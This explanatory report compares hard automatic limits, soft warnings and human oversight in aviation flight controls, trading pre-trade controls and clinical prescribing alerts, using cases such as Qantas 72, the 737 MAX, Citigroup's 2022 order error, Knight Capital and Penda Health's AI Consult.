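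The generations also differ in other ways. Fourth-generation jets had no fatal collisions with terrain in the last decade either, although Airbus credits most of the earlier fall in those accidents to better navigation displays and terrain warnings, introduced with the third generation. Newer aircraft may also be more likely to fly for airlines with better training and maintenance. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) reports a ten-year rate of fatal accidents of all kinds that is about two-thirds lower in the fourth generation than in the third, which suggests a broader improvement.

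The loss-of-control figures may also reflect the benefits of protection but miss some of its harm, because Airbus's definition excludes accidents that are mainly due to the failure of a system or component. Airbus might therefore count a crash caused by a faulty protection system in another category.

Finally, loss-of-control accidents are now so rare that a year without one proves little. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded none across the industry in 2025, when many older aircraft were still flying. The only earlier year without one was 2020.

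A fairer test would compare Airbus's hard-limit jets with Boeing's soft-limit ones on similar routes and at similar airlines. Even that might not settle the question. Suppose each fleet made 100 million flights, and each flight had a 1 in 50 million chance of a fatal loss of control. The expected number of accidents would be two per fleet, but one fleet could easily have one and the other three by chance.

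### How the F-16 saves its pilots

The evidence is clearer for a limit that takes over completely for a few seconds. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pilots can become disoriented, fixate on a target, or pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is meant for these cases.

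Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a system designed to prevent crashes into terrain. A computer uses the aircraft's position and altitude to predict its path and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system prompts the pilot to avoid it. If the pilot does nothing, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a 5-G climb. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot.

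In one case, a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor radioed "Two recover" three times, but the student could not respond. With less than four seconds left, the system pulled the jet out of its dive. Neither an accurate warning nor a system that waited for human approval could have saved this pilot.

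The designers ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because an unnecessary climb could cause an accident in close formation or ruin an attack. Pilots can also switch the system off, which removes its protection.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the designers minimised unnecessary climbs. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The designers used these flights to estimate how late a climb must begin to avoid annoying pilots. The system has to act between that moment and the last one at which the aircraft can still clear the ground, a period called the "nuisance budget".

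Suppose a jet dives at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second. The formula for pulling out of a dive gives a height loss of about 450 metres at 5 G. If pilots would object to a pull-out that began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, the system should start it between about 715 and 450 metres above flat ground. A real system must also allow time to roll upright. Earlier designs set the threshold by height alone, which would give a fast, steep dive much less time than a shallow one.

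Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the familiar climb and two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery gets closer. The arrows carry some risk, since pilots could use them to fly nearer to the ground than they otherwise would.

*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a longer study of ordinary F-16 pilots for the US Air Force's research laboratory. In the first year, trust was "moderate at best", pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it off. By the third year, trust was very high and universal. In the meantime, pilots had learned more about the system, more of them had experienced a recovery, and a video of the student's rescue had become famous. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes, but it does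 show that pilots will accept a machine that takes the controls from them. A new kind of needless activation caused growing concern in the second year, but by the third a fix was on its way.

Before the system entered service, Air Force researchers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real ones, the true failure rate would very probably be below 0.2%. But these were planned tests that measured whether the aircraft recovered once the system acted, not how often the system would act needlessly in combat training. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in service. The company benefits from a high count, but it is easier to tell that the system saved an unconscious pilot in a diving jet than why one generation of airliners crashes less than another.

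The F-16 system also meets most of the objections Rogers had raised to a similar proposal for a large Airbus. Rogers thought it "unconscionable" for software to make the aircraft climb automatically after a terrain warning if the pilot could not override it. Such warnings had gone off at high altitude because the radar that measures height had picked up another aircraft below. The F-16 system uses a map of the ground, waits until the last moment to act, and can be overridden. A conscious pilot can therefore stop a mistaken climb, and the aircraft will still climb if the pilot is unconscious.

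### When the limit believes a bad sensor

The most serious failures have happened when false information triggered a limit. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose dropped sharply twice within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011).

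One of the aircraft's three air-data units had begun to send brief, false readings, including very high angles of attack. When one unit's reading differed too much from the other two, the flight computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single false reading, but if a second one arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as real. That happened on this flight, and the computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

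The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not seem to respond. An override button might have shortened the dive, but it would probably not have prevented most of the injuries, because people hit the ceiling almost at once. The remedy was a better test of the data, which Airbus then provided by changing the algorithm.

Engineers could read every line of the faulty rule, but nobody had noticed this gap. The investigators knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. A fixed rule is easier to inspect than a learned model, but people inspecting it find only the problems they think to look for.

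The Boeing 737 MAX had a much worse design. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could counter MCAS with the trim switches, but it could activate again five seconds later and keep doing so as long as the sensor reading was high.

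In October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), the crew countered the nose-down commands more than 20 times before losing control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The Ethiopian investigators' final report (2022) mainly blamed MCAS and traced the false reading to an electrical fault. US and French investigators instead attributed the false reading to an impact with an object, probably a bird, and thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

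An override is of little use if pilots don't know what they are overriding or cannot apply it in time. Pilots could override MCAS by using the trim switches or turning off the electric trim, and a different Lion Air crew had done so on the same aircraft the night before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crews in both crashes had to diagnose the problem amid several other warnings. The Ethiopian crew did turn off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand.

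Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. The new version acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the controls.

### The A320 recall was a different kind of failure

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of US investigators' records, reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and that there were 22 minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA, adds that the autopilot corrected the aircraft after four or five seconds. The aircraft probably pitched down while switching between two of its elevator aileron computers, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll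 it.

The evidence so far points to a fault in a computer that carries out commands, rather than a protection that wrongly judged the aircraft to be in danger. Letting pilots override the limits would not repair corrupted commands. Any fly-by-wire aircraft could have this kind of fault, whether its limits were hard, soft or missing.

Airbus (2025) said intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, disputes this because solar radiation was unusually low that day. Low solar radiation does not rule out other radiation, though. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that a single high-energy particle, such as a cosmic ray, can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. Daniels, an engineer who has written safety-critical aircraft software, suspects this happens quite often at cruising altitude.

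Aircraft normally tolerate such errors. Three channels can make the same calculation, so that two correct results outvote a wrong one. Software can also keep three copies of important data. Daniels guesses that the A320's latest software added a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked enough protection of its own. Airbus has not confirmed this.

Investigators had not published a final explanation by the middle of 2026. In *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026), EASA, the European aviation regulator, still described a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor". According to the directive, EASA acted before the cause was certain because the fault could, in the worst case, move the aircraft's tail surfaces far enough to overload the structure.

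The first orders came on 28 November 2025. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that they affected about 6,000 aircraft, about 60% of the A320 family in service. Most needed only a return to the previous software, but about 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported three days later that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

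The flawed update behind the recall put thousands of aircraft at risk at once, whereas one pilot's mistake usually affects one flight. But a software flaw is easier to correct everywhere. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of work, or $255 in labour, for each of about 550 US aircraft. Retraining all their pilots would have taken much longer.

### When a controller and a machine disagree

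Pilots sometimes receive conflicting instructions from a person and a machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units communicate and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

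According to the German investigators' final report (2004), an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the 757's crew received one to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

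The controller was working alone and did not know what TCAS had told either crew. The investigators found that international rules and the airlines' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's pilots could follow either the controller or TCAS, but they had no clear rule for choosing and only seconds to decide.

International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, because TCAS coordinates two aircraft, and a crew that departs from its instruction can defeat the other crew's correct response. The rule does not depend on machines generally judging better than controllers. A pilot who overrides a limit in an isolated aircraft mainly puts that aircraft at risk, but a crew that overrides TCAS also endangers people who cannot know about it in time.

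### What separates good limits from bad ones

A good limit must reliably detect when its own information is wrong. The software must compare sensors properly, since having several is not enough. The Qantas aircraft had three and the 737 MAX had two. Engineers must also test the comparison against both intermittent and steady faults. When the sensors disagree, it may be safest for the limit to switch itself off, as the new MCAS does. But the Air France crash shows that losing the protection can also be dangerous, so pilots need a clear warning when it switches off and regular practice flying without it.

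A limit should also have no more power than its purpose requires. The F-16's system takes over completely, but only for a few seconds and only when waiting longer would lead to a crash. The original MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly without comparable evidence of danger. If a false intervention can do serious harm before anyone can respond, an override cannot make up for poor data, and designers need to restrict how strongly or how often the limit can act.

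Where there is time to respond, the override must be easy to find and use under stress, and pilots must know when to use it. Unlike a warning, a limit that acts unless the pilot stops it can save a pilot who is unconscious. If several aircraft have to act together, the people involved need to know in advance whose instruction comes first.

Whether a limit should be hard depends on whether a pilot could ever have a good reason to exceed it. A stalled wing produces less lift, so when the sensors are right, a hard limit on the angle of attack takes away almost nothing a pilot could use. Pulling more than 2.5 G, however, might damage the aircraft but keep it from hitting the ground. A deliberate override therefore makes more sense for the load limit, as it does for reverse thrust on a wet runway, although nobody has yet shown that airline pilots would use one well.

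## Are warnings enough to stop a trading error?

Trading allows a more direct comparison of warnings and hard blocks than aviation does, because banks often apply both to the same order. Overrides are also less urgent, since a trader whose order hits a limit can usually wait for a colleague to release it, while a pilot close to the ground may have only seconds to exceed one. The best-documented case, at Citigroup in 2022, suggests that warnings alone cannot be relied on to stop a very large mistake. An earlier failure at the broker Knight Capital suggests that trading firms cannot rely on people watching a fast algorithm either.

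### Checks before an order reaches the market

A pre-trade control is a check that software runs on an order before sending it to an exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept in its own rulebook after leaving the EU, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have several:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set price limits
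- maximum order values and volumes, which stop orders for an unusually large sum of money or number of shares
- message limits, which cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send
- execution throttles, which switch off a trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on

Firms must also have a kill switch, which lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Unlike the pre-trade controls, which machines enforce, the kill switch gives people a veto over trading that has already begun, though it cannot undo completed trades.

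The US equivalent is the market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), brokers must reject orders that would take them or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, exceed suitable limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The rule covers orders typed by people as well as those generated by computers, according to staff guidance in the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The software must reject a bad order before it reaches the exchange. Sending the order and immediately trying to cancel it is not enough, because somebody might trade against it first.

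Traders often can't override these limits themselves, but their firms can, so someone other than the person who wants the trade decides whether the block was a mistake. In the EU and the UK, a firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. US brokers may raise a credit or capital limit after it has blocked orders, but they must follow supervisory procedures and record their reasons.

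### How $58 million became $444 billion

In May 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Citigroup's London trading company a total of £61.6 million for failures in its trading controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) focuses on a single error, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier problems.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a client asked the bank to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares. One tool for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the bank's order system. The system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. At about $7,684 per unit, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion,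 more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader did check the size, but in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. Only 18 lines were visible at a time. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling through the list. A final pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

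The orders went to an algorithm that splits large orders into small pieces and spreads them over the day. The regulators give different totals for what it received because they counted at different points:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest go to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
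| That system rejects some because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm starts work on the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The last two amounts add up to $1.4 billion less than $189 billion, probably because the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of trading, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

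### What the hard blocks prevented

This comes close to a natural experiment, because hard and soft blocks applied to the same mistake by the same trader. The trader overrode every soft warning with one click. If the 65 hard blocks had been soft, the trader would almost certainly have overridden them with the same click and released another $248 billion of orders.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on a basket's total value since May 2013, and in 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft block on the total, set at $100 million. According to the FCA, a hard block like New York's would have cancelled the whole basket before any order reached the algorithm. London added a $4 billion hard block 11 days after the error.

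The hard blocks London did have were too narrow. They stopped any order for a single company's shares above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but let the rest of the basket through. A better rule might have held the whole basket for review, because when 58 orders in a basket are impossibly large, the other 291 are probably wrong too. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but applied it only to orders that bypassed the algorithms. The FCA found that this block, too, would have stopped the entire basket.

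The comparison does not show that every warning should become a hard block. London's soft limit on a single order was $50 million, and its hard limit was $2 billion. Banks can set low thresholds for warnings because traders can quickly dismiss a mistaken one. A hard block at $50 million would catch more errors, but it would also stop many legitimate orders, and the risk department would have to release each one. With a hard block at $4 billion for a basket, false blocks are probably rare, and waiting for a colleague's approval is a small burden compared with the possible loss.

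But a high limit can still let large errors through. Someone who meant to sell $58 million could enter an order nearly 69 times too large without reaching $4 billion. Other hard limits might stop parts of such an order. After the error, for example, Citigroup cut its limit for a single company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. For any part these limits didn't stop, the bank would again depend on the trader to heed a warning.

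Hard blocks also help against dishonest traders, whom a soft warning cannot stop because they already know the order is wrong. The FCA notes that a hard limit on a basket's total value reduces the risk of someone deliberately misusing the system to commit a crime, though it stresses that this order was an honest mistake.

### Why the warnings did not work

The number of warnings was part of the problem. To read all 711, a trader would have had to go through about 40 screens. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing market data, it showed only that the system could not find the value.

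Traders may also have been used to clicking through warnings. In an unrelated incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up and sent an order with the wrong price limits. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that people may have become used to dismissing warnings because of the design. This would be the same alert fatigue that hospitals report, although neither regulator measured how often the desk's warnings were false.

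Fatigue alone is a weaker explanation for why the final pop-up didn't stop the order, because the pop-up was short and gave a value of about $196 billion. The trader had just seen a field that seemed to confirm the order was for 58 million, and may have paid little attention to the new figure. That field only repeated what the trader had typed, with a minus sign added, so it gave no independent evidence. A check has to use something besides the input that may be wrong, such as the client's request or a separately calculated value.

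The FCA thinks better warnings would have helped. It criticised Citigroup for putting every warning into a single pop-up and for letting traders override them all without reading them. A single message that the basket was 7,600 times larger than the trader's usual order might have stopped the trader where hundreds of lines about individual shares did not. The case cannot show whether it would have, because the trader was never shown such a message.

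In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa overrode its soft blocks appropriately. The bank therefore could not tell whether traders were dismissing only false warnings or correct ones too.

Some traders could also change their hard limits, which made those limits soft in practice. From January 2020 to February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum value in a system that gives clients automatic price quotes. They did not have the approval that the bank's policy required, and did not know they needed it.

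### The people who were supposed to notice

Citigroup also had people watching its orders in real time. Within six seconds of the algorithm's start, their screens received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. The alerts did not stop anything, so they were useful only if somebody responded.

The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. The team had handed its monitoring to a desk that usually watched trades for outside clients. While answering clients' questions about the falling market, that desk's staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out what was happening, but they did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system.

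A separate team was watching for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

The trader eventually found the mistake after opening a risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. Because of that trade, the screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but it showed one of $800 million that would gain if they fell, and it was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

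This counts in favour of human judgement, because the trader understood at once that the figure made no sense. But the trader had opened the screen for another reason. The delay also did less harm than it might have, because the algorithm spread its orders over the day, selling only about $100 million of shares a minute on average.

Some of the automatic controls were also weak. One suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it until after the error. The control suspended only eight orders on the day of the error.

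### When the algorithm makes the mistake

At Knight Capital, a computer caused the error and people were supposed to stop it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight accounted for about a tenth of US trading in listed shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for this system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched it on. The old function was also faulty, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares already traded and had not retested the function.

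When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old function and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already bought or sold. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

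Knight's staff had several chances to stop the error. From about 8 a.m., the firm's software sent them 97 emails that described the old function as disabled. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm when Knight exceeded them, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

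Suspecting the new code, staff then removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began to run the old function too. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its system stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause.

An automatic limit could have taken effect much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate an enforced limit would have stopped trading within about a second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies run by another group.

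Knight was not using human approval in the strict sense, because nobody had to accept each order before it went out, and nobody could have done so at 1,500 trades a second. But people could have approved the new software. The SEC found that a second technician's check of the installation might have revealed the missed server and prevented the episode.

### Why speed makes late intervention expensive

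If an error loses money at a steady rate *r*, the total loss before people stop it is roughly

*r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

Here *t*₁ is the time they take to notice the problem, *t*₂ the time to find its cause and *t*₃ the time to stop it. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, so stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. A system ten times as fast would have lost that much in 30 seconds, which might not be enough time to read the alert and decide what to do.

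Unlike a warning, a hard block on total exposure stops trading at a fixed limit. A faster system only reaches that limit sooner. The limit does not cap the loss exactly, because prices may still move against the firm while it sells what it has already bought.

A kill switch helps mainly by removing *t*₂, because people can stop trading before they understand the fault. This works only if somebody has clear authority to use it and knows when to. Staff may still hesitate because a shutdown can interrupt customers' legitimate orders, as it would have at Knight. The EU and UK rules therefore require firms to plan how they will use a kill switch and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

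People also depend on machines for alerts. In May 2021 a Citigroup system began sending duplicate orders for one company's shares at about 600 a second. A software bug had disabled the control that should have stopped the duplicates, and because that control also produced the alerts, the bank's monitoring staff received none. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped it by 14:45, after the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably gone unnoticed for about ten minutes. Human monitors can act as a backup only if they have a source of information that still works when the control fails.

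### What regulators expect when AI does the trading

Regulators have not treated human involvement as a replacement for automatic controls. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued guidance for national supervisors. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading still counts as algorithmic even if a person intervenes, as long as an algorithm determines any individual parameter of the order, except for routing or processing after the trade. So if an AI system chooses the price and a trader approves it, the firm must still follow the rules on algorithmic trading.

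The guidance also covers firms' use of AI, which ESMA says is increasingly common in algorithmic trading. It is non-binding and aims to help supervisors assess the new risks. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, the guidance draws partly on a 2022 review of pre-trade controls by national supervisors.

A size limit can work on a trading system that nobody fully understands, because applying it requires only the order's value, not an explanation of why a trained model chose the order. Under the EU and UK rules, a person designated by senior management must still authorise a new algorithm or a substantial update, and the firm must set limits on its orders and positions before using it. People must also monitor the algorithm while it trades. The European Commission explains in the EU regulation that different types of risk call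 for different types of control.

Human oversight can still be weak under these rules. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but in some cases it was unclear who was responsible for them. Some compliance staff did not understand the controls well, which limited their ability to challenge how their firms traded. The FCA required two of the firms to give formal assurances that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

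### How far the trading evidence goes

The Citigroup and Knight errors became public because the firms' controls failed. When a trader reads a warning, notices an extra zero and cancels the order, the error does not appear in an enforcement notice. Soft warnings may therefore prevent many more errors than these cases suggest. Hard blocks may also cause unreported harm, such as a delayed hedge that costs the bank money when prices move. The FCA's review of ten firms is less selective, but it assessed whether the firms had suitable controls and did not count the errors each control caught or the good orders it stopped.

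The Knight case also shows that a rule requiring a limit may not produce one that works. The US market access rule already required firms to block orders above preset capital limits, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls met the rule. The SEC (2013) later fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

The controls in these cases are fixed rules about price, size, number and exposure. They can catch errors that make an order obviously abnormal, but not a bad order that looks normal. If the Citigroup trader had typed the correct amount but bought the shares instead of selling them, the order would have doubled the risk it was meant to offset, and a size limit would not have stopped it. A learned checker that read the client's request might catch such a mistake. But it would have to infer what the trader intended, so it would probably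 block more good orders than a rule that stops only baskets above $4 billion.

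## Which check catches more errors in medicine?

In medicine, unlike in aviation and trading, researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without a check. Software that checks clinicians can change what they prescribe and reduce the errors that reviewers find in their notes, but there is much less evidence that patients end up healthier. Researchers have run fewer experiments of clinicians checking an AI, and in the main ones the clinicians added little accuracy. No study found so far compares the two designs on the same patients.

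### A near-hard block on a dangerous drug pair

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Brian Strom, who led a trial of a stronger alert for this pair, called it one of the very few drug interactions known to matter. The trial ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one group, according to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, the new alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop", but by the definitions used here it is a soft block, because clinicians could override it with some effort. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at these hospitals.

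The clinicians' 8,826 orders for either drug set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57.2% of alerts succeeded in the group with the new block, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The software therefore stopped about four times as large a share of these orders as the usual human check. The ten-minute limit may have favoured the software, since a pharmacist who persuaded a doctor an hour later would not have counted as a success.

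After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the new alert had delayed treatment for four patients. Two went without the antibiotic and two without warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. KFF Health News' *Computer-Assisted Decisions Can Sometimes Cause Problems For Prescribing* describes them as rare cases in which both drugs were appropriate, so these were false blocks. None of the patients came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the alert would so obviously work that giving the control group only the pharmacist would be unethical.

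The board was weighing the orders the new block stopped against the treatments it delayed. The block produced 194 alerts, and clinicians dropped the order after 111 of them. At the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26, so the block stopped roughly 85 more orders, or 21 for each delayed treatment. If all 85 were mistakes, the block was worth having unless a delay did more than 21 times as much harm as giving both drugs. But every dropped order counted as a success in the trial, whether or not the patient needed the drug, and the trial was far too small to measure how many bleeds the block prevented.

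The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, such as an HIV infection. A pharmacist can hear the doctor's reason and approve the order at once, which the software could not do.

### Do prescribing alerts help patients?

In 2018, researchers at Yale University reviewed 32 studies of hard-stop alerts. These were close to hard blocks, since only a third party could override them, if anyone could. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, most of the studies found that the alerts improved care. Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and the hard stops worked better in three. None of the four compared how often each kind caused adverse events, so the review doesn't show whether the delays in Philadelphia were typical.

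The review also found that clinicians sometimes evaded hard stops. When one hospital's software required notes to state the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy, clinicians reported avoiding that note template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. A false entry can mislead everyone who later reads the record, and the simple inequality for a worthwhile check leaves out this harm. Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals had involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints.

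*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of all kinds of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, including 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, which are more rigorous. Most of the non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after the alert began, and only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes, such as more infections in winter.

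Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter hospital stay. One found a rise in infections after surgery, although its researchers considered the rate acceptable.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* notes that clinicians often override alerts. Alerts still make prescribing safer if the orders clinicians do change are usually the dangerous ones. A low override rate is therefore a poor target for a hospital, which could reach it by blocking orders more strictly, as in Philadelphia, without making the alerts more accurate.

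### A learned checker in Nairobi

Nearly all the alerts in these reviews follow fixed rules. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both fixed rules and a learned checker. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first built decision trees into its medical records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Within a year, clinicians were following them more than 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%, though other efforts to improve quality at the time probably contributed. But the rules covered only certain conditions, and clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and planning treatment.

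In February 2024 Penda added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, AI Consult, checks every visit without being asked. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reads what is there and returns one of three signals:

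- Green means that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow offers advice that the clinician can choose to open.
- Red brings up a message that the clinician must view and acknowledge before going on.

The clinician can carry on unchanged after acknowledging a red alert, so it is a soft block.

Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions also raised so many red alerts about incomplete medical histories that Penda relaxed that standard, though it kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse.

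One of the clinical officers, Vyonne Njeri, gave an example in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, which she took for a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect present from birth. A fixed rule could also have flagged the heart rate, but only if somebody had thought to write one. Because the alert also suggested what to do next, AI Consult is partly an adviser as well as a checker.

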